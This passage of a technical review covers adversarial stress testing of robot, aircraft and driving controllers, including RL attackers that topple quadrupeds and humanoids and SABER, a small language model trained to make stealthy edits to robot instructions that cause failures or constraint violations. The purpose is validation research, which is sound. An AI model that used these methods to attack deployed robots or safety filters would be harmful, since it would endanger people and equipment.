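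Bui and colleagues also reversed the masking test by hiding the victim from the attacker. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate dropped from 38% to 1%, while the win rate of the attacker trained with the original method dropped only from 56% to 48%. That attacker seems to have learned a pose that works on this runner almost regardless of what the runner does.

### Pushing a quadruped, 2024

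Shi and colleagues attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to look for failures that a robot might meet in service, where an opponent writhing on the floor is uncommon.

Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple controller that walks without a view of the terrain. In simulation, they told the robot to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. At every control step, the attacker could choose a new horizontal push to the robot's trunk of up to 100 newtons along each axis, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram load. They deliberately weakened the attacker by allowing sideways pushes in only one direction.

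They compared the attacker with four standard push tests under the same force limit:

- a constant push, chosen at random
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- full-strength pushes in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a brief impact lasting 0.2 seconds

The learned attacker made the robot fall every time, but none of the four tests did in 1,000 trials. With no falls in that many trials, the true failure rate under random pushes is probably below about 0.3%, so an engineer relying on these tests would have had good reason to pass the controller.

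The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from learning. The attacker could change its push at every control step, while the standard tests either held each push for at least two seconds or struck only once. Random pushes that changed just as quickly would have been a closer match, although they would tend to cancel out.

Training on random pushes did not fully protect the robot either. Shi and colleagues trained a similar controller that could also sense the terrain, and during training they applied random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. Engineers widely use this technique, called domain randomisation, to prepare simulated controllers for the real world. The resulting controller withstood larger attacks than one trained without it, but a learned attacker limited to the same 100 newtons still made the robot fall.

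Left to itself, the attacker tended to flip its output between the two extremes of its range. Real disturbances seldom do this, so Shi and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the attacker's training objective:

$$c\,\prod_i\|\theta^i\|_\infty$$

Here $\theta^i$ is the matrix of weights in the $i$-th layer of the attacker's network, $\|\theta^i\|_\infty$ measures how much that layer can amplify its input, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The product is an upper limit on how sharply the attacker's output can change with its input. Keeping it small makes the attacks smoother. The choice of reward also mattered, since reversing the controller's own training reward did not make the robot fall.

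### A contest with human testers

Engineers usually look for such weaknesses by hand, pushing the robot around and adding noise to its sensors. To test how well this works, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller in simulation. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot, again with up to 100 newtons along each axis. They could also override its sideways speed by up to 0.5 metres per second and its turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second. Each volunteer had five minutes to attack the controller after learning the controls.

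Three of the 100 made the robot fall. For a fairer comparison, Shi and colleagues trained a new attacker that could not read the robot's joints. It could change its output only five times a second, since people cannot move a joystick much faster.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll rate during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
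| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned attacker | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

The learned attacker was faster than the best volunteer even at joystick speed, so its advantage does not depend entirely on rapid pushes. But it had practised far more, with a full training run in simulation compared with five minutes for each volunteer. The contest shows that a short manual test is likely to miss this weakness, but it did not test what an expert could find in a week.

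### The Subterranean Challenge controller

The second target was much harder. It was the walking controller used by the winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in real underground environments. The controller senses the terrain around it and has a memory of recent steps, and it rarely fails in the field. Shi and colleagues gave the attacker three channels, each with tight limits:

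- **Commands:** up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways, and up to 0.5 radians per second of turning.
- **Orientation error:** up to 3 degrees added to the robot's estimate of its own roll, pitch and yaw.
- **Foot forces:** up to 15 newtons on the feet, to imitate stumbling and slipping.

They also let each value change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second control step, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees.

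Shi and colleagues trained a separate attacker for every combination of commands, orientation errors and foot forces. Attackers that used any two of these channels, or all three, could make the robot fall, but those that used only one could not. The paper reports only whether each combination succeeded, so it does not show which pair works best or how often it works. The results also depend on the limits set on the attacks, because a large enough push would topple any robot. Still, a laboratory that tested the controller against pushes, sensor drift and awkward commands one at a time would have missed these failures.

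The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) still relies on this experiment as its quantitative evidence that combined attacks succeed where single ones fail. It also cites the experiment as proof that attackers can exploit particular phases of the robot's stride, but the comparison of channels did not vary the timing of the attack. The attacker received the controller's gait phase as an input, so it could plausibly have timed its actions to the stride, but that is a guess.

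In simulation, the attacker also used terrain measurements. On stairs, it turned the robot and steered it towards an edge before tipping it over. On flat ground, it attacked at once. Nobody had programmed this strategy, and a tester who studied only flat ground would have missed it.

### Does the attack work on the real robot?

Shi and colleagues ran a simulation-trained attack on a physical ANYmal, because a simulated fall might only reveal a flaw in the simulator. The attack used only commands and orientation errors, because the foot forces were available only in simulation. They tested on flat ground for safety and stopped the run once the robot was clearly toppling, to avoid damaging it.

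With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality. When Shi and colleagues scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, it stayed up in both. This is good evidence that the weakness is in the controller, not the simulator. The 2-degree threshold is less certain, because they tested it by shrinking the errors of an existing attack, and an attacker trained specifically for that limit might still have made the robot fall.

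To judge whether a 3-degree orientation error is realistic, the study compared the robot's own orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements while the robot walked on flat indoor ground. The error peaked at almost 3 degrees, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery surfaces, so errors of the required size occur in normal operation. To cause a fall, however, these errors must also occur in a harmful order and coincide with the wrong commands. The study does not estimate how often that would happen by chance, so it shows that the failure is possible under realistic limits, but not that it is likely.

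Shi and colleagues also found weaknesses in a model predictive controller, which uses no neural network. This kind of controller plans each movement by solving an optimisation problem with an explicit model of the robot's physics. In simulation, an attacker with the same command and orientation limits toppled a smaller quadruped, the Unitree A1, running an open-source version.

### Humanoids since 2025

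Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Keep on Going*, extended the approach to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They attacked two kinds of controller in simulation, one that walks over uneven terrain and one that copies recorded human movements such as dancing. Their attacker can simultaneously shift each joint-angle reading by up to 0.015 radians (less than one degree), change each motor's torque by up to 5%, and add similarly small errors to the other sensor readings and the controller's output.

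It also decides when to attack. At each step $t$ it sets a switch $b_t$ to 1 to disturb the robot or to 0 to leave it alone, and it pays a price $\lambda$ for every step on which it acts:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R_t\Big]-\lambda\sum_t b_t$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the attacker's reward for unbalancing the robot. Zhang, Cao and colleagues set the penalty for each attacked step at 0.1 and the reward for a fall at 1, so ten attacked steps cancel the reward for a fall. The attacker therefore has to look for moments when a little interference has a large effect. In one run it did not attack while the robot was on flat ground, then attacked a few times as the robot prepared to climb a flight of stairs, and made it fall. It attacked more often on harder terrain, and more often during dancing than during plain walking.

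In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared this attacker with random disturbances drawn from the same range. Success means the robot stayed upright through the task.

| Controller's training | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |

As in the ANYmal experiments, good performance under random noise gives little assurance against a disturbance chosen to suit the moment. The contrast is sharper here because the second controller had trained on exactly this kind of random noise and handled it well. Retraining against the attacker restored most of the lost performance.

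This attacker has more information than a strict rollout-only attacker would. It observes things the robot's controller cannot, including ground friction, the robot's mass and the strength of each motor. Its updates also use the controller's own training reward. The attacker ran only in simulation. The trials on the physical G1 measured how well the retrained controllers crossed real terrain and followed a dance.

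In other recent work, Sagar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack robot arms by changing colours, object shapes and lighting instead of pushing. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) returned to a simulated ANYmal, but it falls outside the rollout-only category because it combines a learned attacker with gradients.

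In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a search method without reinforcement learning to attack safety filters, which override a robot's movements when it is about to hit something. Their tool gives the robot an extra errand through the normal user interface. The errand is harmless in itself, but it leaves the robot in a position from which the filter can no longer prevent a collision. The tool finds these errands with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates and concentrates on the region where the best ones lie. Across 35 vulnerable simulated scenarios, it found 1.86 times as many attacks as random search. It also made a real G1 humanoid collide while carrying out a task.

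## What should the attacker be rewarded for?

The reward determines which failures an attacker finds. An attacker rewarded for making a robot walk poorly may never knock it over. If any collision is rewarded, the attacker may learn to steer a simulated pedestrian into a car that has already stopped.

### Reversing the victim's own reward

The simplest choice is to reverse the sign of the reward that trained the victim. Researchers call this zero-sum because the attacker gains whatever the victim loses. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this reward against two simulated quadrupeds because it needs little hand-tuning. It also suits the study's measurements, which include the victim's average reward per step.

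However, a walking controller's training reward covers more than staying upright, with terms for following the commanded speed, lifting the feet and sparing the motors. When Shi and colleagues reversed the reward of their simple ANYmal controller, the attacker made the robot track its speed badly and use more torque, but the robot kept walking. They explain that a fall gives a reward of 0, whereas a struggling robot keeps incurring penalties, which count as positive reward for the attacker. In a hypothetical case where the controller scores −0.5 on every step of bad walking, the attacker would earn 200 points by keeping the robot stumbling for 400 more steps, but nothing by toppling it at once.

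A different training reward could have the opposite effect. If the controller scored +0.5 per step even while walking badly, a fall would stop it from collecting more reward, so the reversed reward would favour falls. A tester who reverses a reward therefore needs to check how a fall changes the attacker's total reward. Gleave and colleagues avoided this problem because their games rewarded only the final result.

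### Rewarding failure directly

Shi and colleagues built a new reward around failure. At each step the attacker receives

$$r_t=-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+c_{\text{orient}}\,g_z+c_{\text{shake}}\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+c_{\text{torque}}\sum_j\max\Big(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1\Big)$$

The first term costs the attacker one point for every step that the robot survives, so an early failure limits the loss. The other three are helper terms, which provide feedback before the attacker has caused a single fall:

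- **Tilt:** $g_z$ measures the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body. It is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as the robot tips over.
- **Shaking:** $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches. Squaring them makes violent rocking worth much more than gentle swaying.
- **Torque:** $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$ and $\tau_{\lim,j}$ is its soft limit. The term is zero until a joint exceeds its limit.

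Shi and colleagues then removed parts of the reward and trained the attacker again.

| Attacker's reward | Training iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Reversed training reward | 320 | No |
| No survival penalty | 280 | No |
| No tilt or shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

Without the survival penalty, the attacker was not directly rewarded for ending the run and could keep earning points from a robot that shook without falling. The helper terms mainly affected training time, which was about three times as long when some of them were missing. The study gives one result per setting, so the gap between 650 and 720 iterations may be due to chance.

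The weights of the helper terms also influence the type of failure. Shi and colleagues caused falls with weights of 0.1 for tilt, 0.05 for shaking and 5 for torque. With all three set to zero, the attacker made the robot's body hit one of its own front legs. With a torque weight of 20 and no other helper terms, the attacker overloaded a knee motor by making the robot land on one foot. They do not report how often each setting produced the failure described, and they note that different random starting points can also produce different attacks.

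The smoothness penalty, which discourages the attacker from jumping between extremes, is part of the training loss and does not depend on what happens to the robot. It grows with the product of the amplification factors of the attacker network's layers. If three layers have factors of 2, 1.5 and 2, a change of 0.01 in every input can change the output by at most 0.06. The product would have to be far larger for a small movement to flip the output from full force in one direction to full force in the other. Because the robot's state can change quickly, the penalty does not directly limit how fast the output changes over time. Shi and colleagues therefore also set a hard limit on the change in output per control step when attacking the Subterranean Challenge controller.

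### Searching for the most likely failure

Within its attack budget, Shi and colleagues' attacker pays nothing for using its full strength, so its success does not show how likely the failure is. Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues applied to the ACAS X collision-warning system, instead charges the attacker for every improbable disturbance. A disturbance is anything random in the victim's surroundings, such as a gust, a sensor error or another pilot's manoeuvre. The tester must supply a model $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ that gives the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The attacker then looks for the sequence with the highest total likelihood that still ends in failure:

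$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Reinforcement learning adds rewards together, so Lee and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E&\text{if the run ends in failure}\\-d&\text{if the run ends without failure}\\\log p(x_t\mid s_t)&\text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance, so the attacker's penalty is smaller for a nearer miss. The gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ must be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than a likely harmless run. Once the attacker has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more probable one.

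For example, suppose a run has ten steps, and each disturbance comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A disturbance of $z$ standard deviations has a log-likelihood of $-z^2/2$, plus a constant that cancels when we compare runs of equal length. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation contribute $10\times(-0.5)=-5$. A single disturbance of four standard deviations, with nothing on the other nine steps, contributes $-16/2=-8$. The difference is 3, so the first run is $e^3\approx20$ times as likely. If both runs cause a failure, the attacker should prefer the ten small disturbances to the single large one.

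### Results for aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched for disturbances with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried. The search returns most often to branches that have scored well, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely visited. They defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and used the distance at closest approach as the miss distance.

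In simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found such a near-collision in 18 of 100 starting situations. With three aircraft, it found one in 25 of 100. When the search found no failure, the team could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. Plain sampling, which draws disturbances from the probability model without trying to cause a failure, found no near-collisions in the same computing time as the tree search.

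In one failure, three aircraft all received conflicting coordination messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it. Other failures required a pilot flying level to climb or dive suddenly towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. The "most likely" failure may therefore be unrealistic if the probability model is inaccurate.

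The team changed the reward slightly to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system ACAS X was designed to replace. They ran two simulators on the same random seeds and rewarded the attacker when one system failed but the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. The ACAS X failures came from 10 starting situations and the TCAS failures from 22. A robotics team could use the same reward to check whether an update has introduced new failures.

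### Results for driving

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. A simulated car approached a crosswalk, and the attacker controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

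| Pedestrians at the start | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep RL | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The difference in steps is smaller than it looks, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number for a tree search by 100 to allow for chance. A single search took about 4.9 million steps in the first case and 16 million in the third, still well above the number for deep reinforcement learning. In the second case, it took about 18,500, far fewer than the 800,000 for deep reinforcement learning. The neural network also received the relative positions and speeds of the car and pedestrians, which the tree search did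 not use.

The rewards are also not true log-likelihoods. Koren and colleagues used $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value in units of its usual spread. In the bell-curve example, this formula gives ten mild disturbances −6.9 and one violent disturbance −1.6, which is the wrong order. It also penalizes many tiny sensor errors too heavily, and tree search had trouble removing them. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree-search rewards without sensor noise, which raised them to −71, −15 and −104. Deep reinforcement learning still scored higher in all three cases, but only by a little in the first.

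A follow-up, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), divided the possible starting positions and speeds into 32 regions. Tree search found a collision from the centre of 21 regions. Two deep reinforcement learning methods, which trained a separate attacker for each centre, found collisions from 29 and 30. A single attacker trained across the whole range found collisions from 25 centres, and in all 32 regions when it could try several starting points in each. This attacker needed only the starting conditions and its own previous action, so the simulator could remain a black box. Its collisions also scored best on average. The follow-up penalised $M$ itself. In the bell-curve example, this penalty would still favour the single violent disturbance, by −4 to −10.

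### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Rewarding the attacker for finding the most likely collision often leads to crashes that the robot under attack could not have prevented. In two of Koren and colleagues' three cases, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. Only the other case, with one pedestrian starting 4 metres away, revealed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they stepped into the road.

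Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found a more extreme example with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that their tree search returned, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it. The reward probably encouraged this, because walking towards a stopped car requires only a few modest accelerations, while making a working car fail to brake may require a rare combination of sensor errors.

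Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One counts a collision as a failure only if the car also broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of proper driving, for more than a chosen share of the run. In tests with one car and one pedestrian, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the original reward. With the new reward, it broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. These results depend on the settings for reaction time and braking, which define what counts as proper driving.

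The other change adds a bonus for failures whose paths differ from those already found. In the test with two cars, the search again returned 25 failures. In four, the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15, so rewarding variety alone did not solve the problem.

Some systems have no obvious probability model. For instance, it is hard to say how likely eight nearby drivers on a motorway are to each brake, accelerate or change lane. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) replaced the likelihood term with a classifier trained on situations people had labelled dangerous or safe. When the classifier is unsure, the reward relies more on the gap to the vehicle ahead. In one of two starting situations, the victim drove improperly for a median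 of 32% of each failed run, up from 21% with a reward based on the gap alone. But without a likelihood term, the search no longer favours probable failures.

Attacks can also be implausible because of how the attacker moves. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests of ship collision avoidance in which the attacker controlled another ship's acceleration at short, regular intervals. That ship sometimes chased the victim continuously or manoeuvred far too aggressively. A later design let the attacker choose only waypoints, each closer to the ship's destination, and choose the next only after reaching the previous one. The routes became more realistic, but the attacker found only near misses. Sitorus and colleagues therefore gave it several ships and a reward that encourages interception and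 discourages abrupt changes of course. For similar reasons, Wu and colleagues penalise conspicuous edits to a robot's instructions.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The attacker gets a sparse reward only when the victim fails, whereas a dense reward gives it graded feedback during the rollout. Sparse rewards are safer because they measure exactly what the tester wants, but they work only if the untrained attacker sometimes succeeds by luck. If it causes a failure in 1% of rollouts and learns with GRPO in groups of eight, the chance that a group contains no failures is $0.99^8\approx92\%$, so most groups give it no learning signal.

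The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing can make this worse. Until the attacker finds its first failure, the easiest way to raise its score is to choose more ordinary disturbances, which usually leave the victim unharmed. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, studied this problem at the crosswalk. In an easy case, with a reward for ending close to the car, deep reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than the other two methods they tested. In two harder cases without the distance reward, deep reinforcement learning found no collision in 100 iterations. Tree search found one in the 50-step case but not in the 100-step case. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance reward, because the pedestrian also started closer in the easy case, where average behaviour was enough to cause a collision.

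The third method, Go-Explore, found collisions in all three cases. It keeps a collection of points reached in earlier runs, returns to a promising one by replaying the same actions, and explores from there. Koren and Kochenderfer then used each collision to train the attacker further, starting from the last moments before the crash and then from progressively earlier points, so the attacker never had to explore far to find a reward. For every method that had found a collision, this training produced collisions that were more likely to occur.

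A language model can also write the dense reward. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates four candidate reward functions in each round of training and trains a separate attacker on each. For Sumo Humans, the final reward combined the attacker's stability, its control of the ring and its success in unbalancing the opponent. It emphasised stability at first and aggression as the attacker won more often. Starting with stability suits this game because an attacker that falls over loses before it can learn anything else.

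Any dense reward can mislead if the attacker finds a way to raise it without causing the intended failure. In driving tests, a distance reward is the same whether the car approaches the pedestrian or the pedestrian approaches the car. Shi and colleagues' torque term carries a similar risk. At the weight they used for falls, one joint that exceeds its limit by 20% adds one point per step, which exactly cancels the penalty for letting the robot survive. Their attacker still learned to cause falls, but the training curve alone would not have shown this. The attacker with the reversed reward also converged, after 320 iterations, without making the robot fall.

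## How is a language model trained to attack a robot through its instructions?

Wu and colleagues built SABER, a small language model that attacks a robot by editing its instructions. SABER takes only text as input, with no view of the table in front of the robot, so each attack is a guess about which wording the robot will handle badly.

### One training episode

An episode starts with a clean rollout, in which the program records whether the victim succeeded, how many actions it took and how often it violated a constraint, for example by colliding with something.

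The attacker then edits the instruction by calling tools. It follows a pattern known as ReAct, in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Each edit has two stages. A "find" call returns the words or characters that the attacker could change, with a short prompt about the possible edits. The attacker chooses one, and an "apply" call carries it out. The tools work at three scales:

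- Character tools insert, delete, replace or swap letters, or change their case. The results look like typing or scanning errors, such as "rnug" for "mug".
- Word tools replace, remove or add a word or part of a word, or swap an attribute.
- Clause tools add a phrase or sentence, such as a request to verify the result, a breakdown into steps or an extra constraint.

The attacker can make up to four such edits and change up to 200 characters, which is generous because "put the bowl on the stove" has only 25. After the last edit, the same victim carries out the edited instruction, and the program compares the new rollout with the clean one.

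### The reward

The attacker's score combines the damage to the robot's performance with a price for conspicuous editing:

$$R=\operatorname{clamp}\big(R_O-\lambda P_{\text{stealth}},\ -1,\ 1.5\big)$$

The first term, $R_O$, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on which of three objectives the attacker is training for:

- For task failure, it is 1 if the attack turned a success into a failure, and 0 otherwise.
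- For action inflation, it rises with the number of extra steps the robot takes.
- For constraint violation, it rises with additional collisions, joint-limit violations, excessive forces and abnormally large movements.

The stealth penalty $P_{\text{stealth}}$ also lies between 0 and 1. It grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ were 0.2, an attack with a penalty of 0.3 would receive a reward of 0.94 when the robot failed and −0.06 when the robot succeeded.

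Wu and colleagues clamp the total between −1 and 1.5 to keep training stable. But as the terms are defined, the total can never exceed 1, so the upper limit has no effect, and the lower limit matters only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

An attacker that leaves the instruction unchanged receives a fixed negative reward. Without this penalty, doing nothing would earn 0, more than any unsuccessful edit, and an attacker that seldom succeeded could learn to stop editing. The reward does not depend on whether the edited instruction still describes the original task, so an edit that tells the robot to put the bowl in the wrong place can also earn the full reward.

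### Training on one victim and testing on six

The attacker is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with three billion parameters. Wu and colleagues used a method called LoRA to train a separate copy for each objective. The extra weights this produces take up about 75 megabytes per attacker.

Wu and colleagues first had GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model that OpenAI released in 2025, attack instructions through the same tools. They trained the Qwen model to imitate these editing sessions so that it could use the tools competently before reinforcement learning began. They then improved the attacker with GRPO, using rollout rewards from a single victim, π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The training set contained the first seven tasks of each of the four LIBERO suites, 28 in all, with eight episodes per task.

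The tests used the remaining three tasks in each suite, with five rollouts per task. The victims were π0.5 and five VLAs that were not used to train the attacker. Each victim's score on a suite is based on 15 rollouts, so one rollout changes it by 6.7 percentage points, and small differences between victims mean little.

### Results

The table shows averages over the six victims. The last two columns give the attacked value divided by the clean one, so 1.00 means no change. Each column comes from the attacker trained for that objective.

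| Suite | Clean success | Success under attack | Drop in points | Action length | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 8.9 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| Goal | 100.0% | 51.1% | 48.9 | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 15.5 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| All four | 93.9% | 73.3% | 20.6 | 1.55 | 1.33 |

Wu and colleagues define attack success as the drop in the victim's success rate. They report an average drop of 20.6 points across four suites, but the Goal suite accounts for about 60% of the total. The average drop on the other three is 11 points.

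The 55% increase in action length partly reflects failed tasks. A robot that cannot complete its task usually keeps moving until the time limit, so attacks that cause failures also lengthen rollouts. Wu and colleagues report action lengths for the action-inflation attacker but not how often the attacked robots still succeeded, so we can't tell how many took a longer route and how many never finished.

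The 33% increase in constraint violations also needs careful interpretation. The clean rollouts averaged 618 violations in about 184 actions, more than three per action, so the measure evidently counts events that occur constantly during ordinary, mostly successful runs. If an attack made the robot move for longer, the count would rise even if each movement were as safe as before.

The attack reduced violations in seven of the 24 combinations of victim and suite, none of them on Goal. The largest drop was for the VLA InternVLA-M1 on Spatial, from 476 violations per rollout to 130. On the same suite, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, dropped from 551 to 326. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edited instruction can occasionally trigger safer or more efficient replanning. A simpler possibility is that the edit disrupts the robot's behaviour, so it touches fewer objects. Deciding between these explanations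 would require knowing how many of the rollouts with fewer violations also completed the task.

The attack carried over to new victims at least as well as it worked on the one used for training.

| Victim | Drop over all suites | Drop on Goal |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (used in training) | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| π0 | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| X-VLA | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 20.0 | 53.3 |
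| DeepThinkVLA | 25.0 | 66.7 |

Four of the five new victims lost more than π0.5 did, so the attacker probably learned edits that work against LIBERO-trained VLAs in general, not just π0.5. Producing intermediate reasoning before acting did not protect InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA, which lost the most on Goal.

The three attackers also learned to edit instructions differently. The task-failure attacker changed 13 characters on average, compared with 64 for constraint violation and 122 for action inflation. Thirteen is 6.5% of the 200-character budget. Wu and colleagues report 10.6%, which is 13 as a share of the action-inflation attacker's 122. Early in training, the attackers relied on adding clauses, which uses more of the budget but works across many tasks. Later they shifted to replacing individual words. Character-level edits contributed little to successful attacks.

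### Why most of the damage falls on Goal

Wu and colleagues think Goal and Long are more vulnerable because they demand more planning, while Spatial and Object depend more on perception. But the drop on Goal is three times the drop on Long. If the amount of planning were decisive, Long should suffer most, since its clean rollouts average 355 actions, while Goal's average 104, the fewest of the four suites.

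A better explanation is that the victims need the instruction on Goal but can often do without it elsewhere. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the camera image does not show whether the robot should turn on the stove or put a bowl on it. In Spatial, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a robot that has memorised the arrangement can do the task without the instruction. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that cause failures. They found that VLAs solved the Spatial tasks from the images alone, so they ran their LIBERO experiments on Goal.

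Several experiments have removed the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gave π0.5 a null prompt in 500 rollouts per suite, and success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on Goal. The fall on Object is smaller but still large, so π0.5 does not ignore language there completely. SABER's edits had no effect on π0.5's success on Object, perhaps because an edited instruction still resembles the familiar one far more than a null prompt does.

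Models also vary in how much they depend on words. In the same study, SmolVLA, a small open VLA, failed all 500 rollouts with a null prompt. Attacking it with SABER might therefore produce a different pattern across the suites.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, traced the tendency to ignore instructions to the training data. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, a policy completed the instructed task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout identified the task, a policy with the same architecture followed a contradictory instruction in 0% of trials. When they trained one policy on both kinds of scene, the figures were 98% and 0%, so a single policy can rely on the instruction in one scene and ignore it in another. The effect was weaker with π0.5, which followed the contradictory instruction in 28% of trials and completed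 neither task in 42%.

Most robot datasets encourage this shortcut. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) points out that they often contain demonstrations of only a few tasks per scene, so the image is usually enough to predict the right movements. In one test, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the robot reached for the soup even though its instructions were still to pick up the dressing.

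*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) gave blank instructions to OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, and found a significant drop in performance only on Long, which would support the planning explanation. But Srikanth and colleagues found wordings that reduced the same model's success on Goal from 97% to 64%, so its behaviour on Goal must depend on the instruction to some extent.

According to an online summary of the red-teaming study by Tong and colleagues, they excluded π0.5 because it succeeded even with prompts that requested no action. This would be further evidence that π0.5 relies on vision, but the claim remains unconfirmed because the study's abstract names π0 and OpenVLA as victims without mentioning an exclusion. SABER's 46.7-point drop on Goal shows that changes in wording can still affect π0.5.

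A low attack success rate on Spatial or Object is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the robot might have made the same movements whatever the instruction.

### What did the training add?

Wu and colleagues compared SABER with GPT-5-mini, using the same tools but no further training.

| Attacker | Tool calls | Characters changed | Drop in success | Action length | Constraint violations |
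|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, frozen | 3.93 | 168.8 | 14.5 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| SABER | 3.10 | 76.5 | 16.7 | 1.38 | 1.27 |

SABER's three damage figures match its results on π0.5 exactly, so the comparison probably covers only the victim it trained against. SABER was barely more effective than the frozen model. The 2.2-point difference in success is little more than one rollout in 60, and the other two measures are nearly the same. Its clearer advantage is that it used 21% fewer tool calls and changed 55% fewer characters, which is respectable for a three-billion-parameter model that began by imitating GPT-5-mini. But training penalised SABER for long edits, and the frozen model had no comparable penalty. A prompt asking for short edits might have closed part of the gap.

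GPT-5-mini was also a small model by 2025 standards, and much stronger ones are now available. So the comparison does not show whether a tester should train an attacker or ask the best current model to write the edits.

The study has no baseline that makes random edits of the same size. If changing 13 characters at random also reduced success on Goal by 40 points, the training would have contributed little. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows what such a baseline could look like. Its tests include destructively overwriting the instruction to find out how much a robot depends on it.

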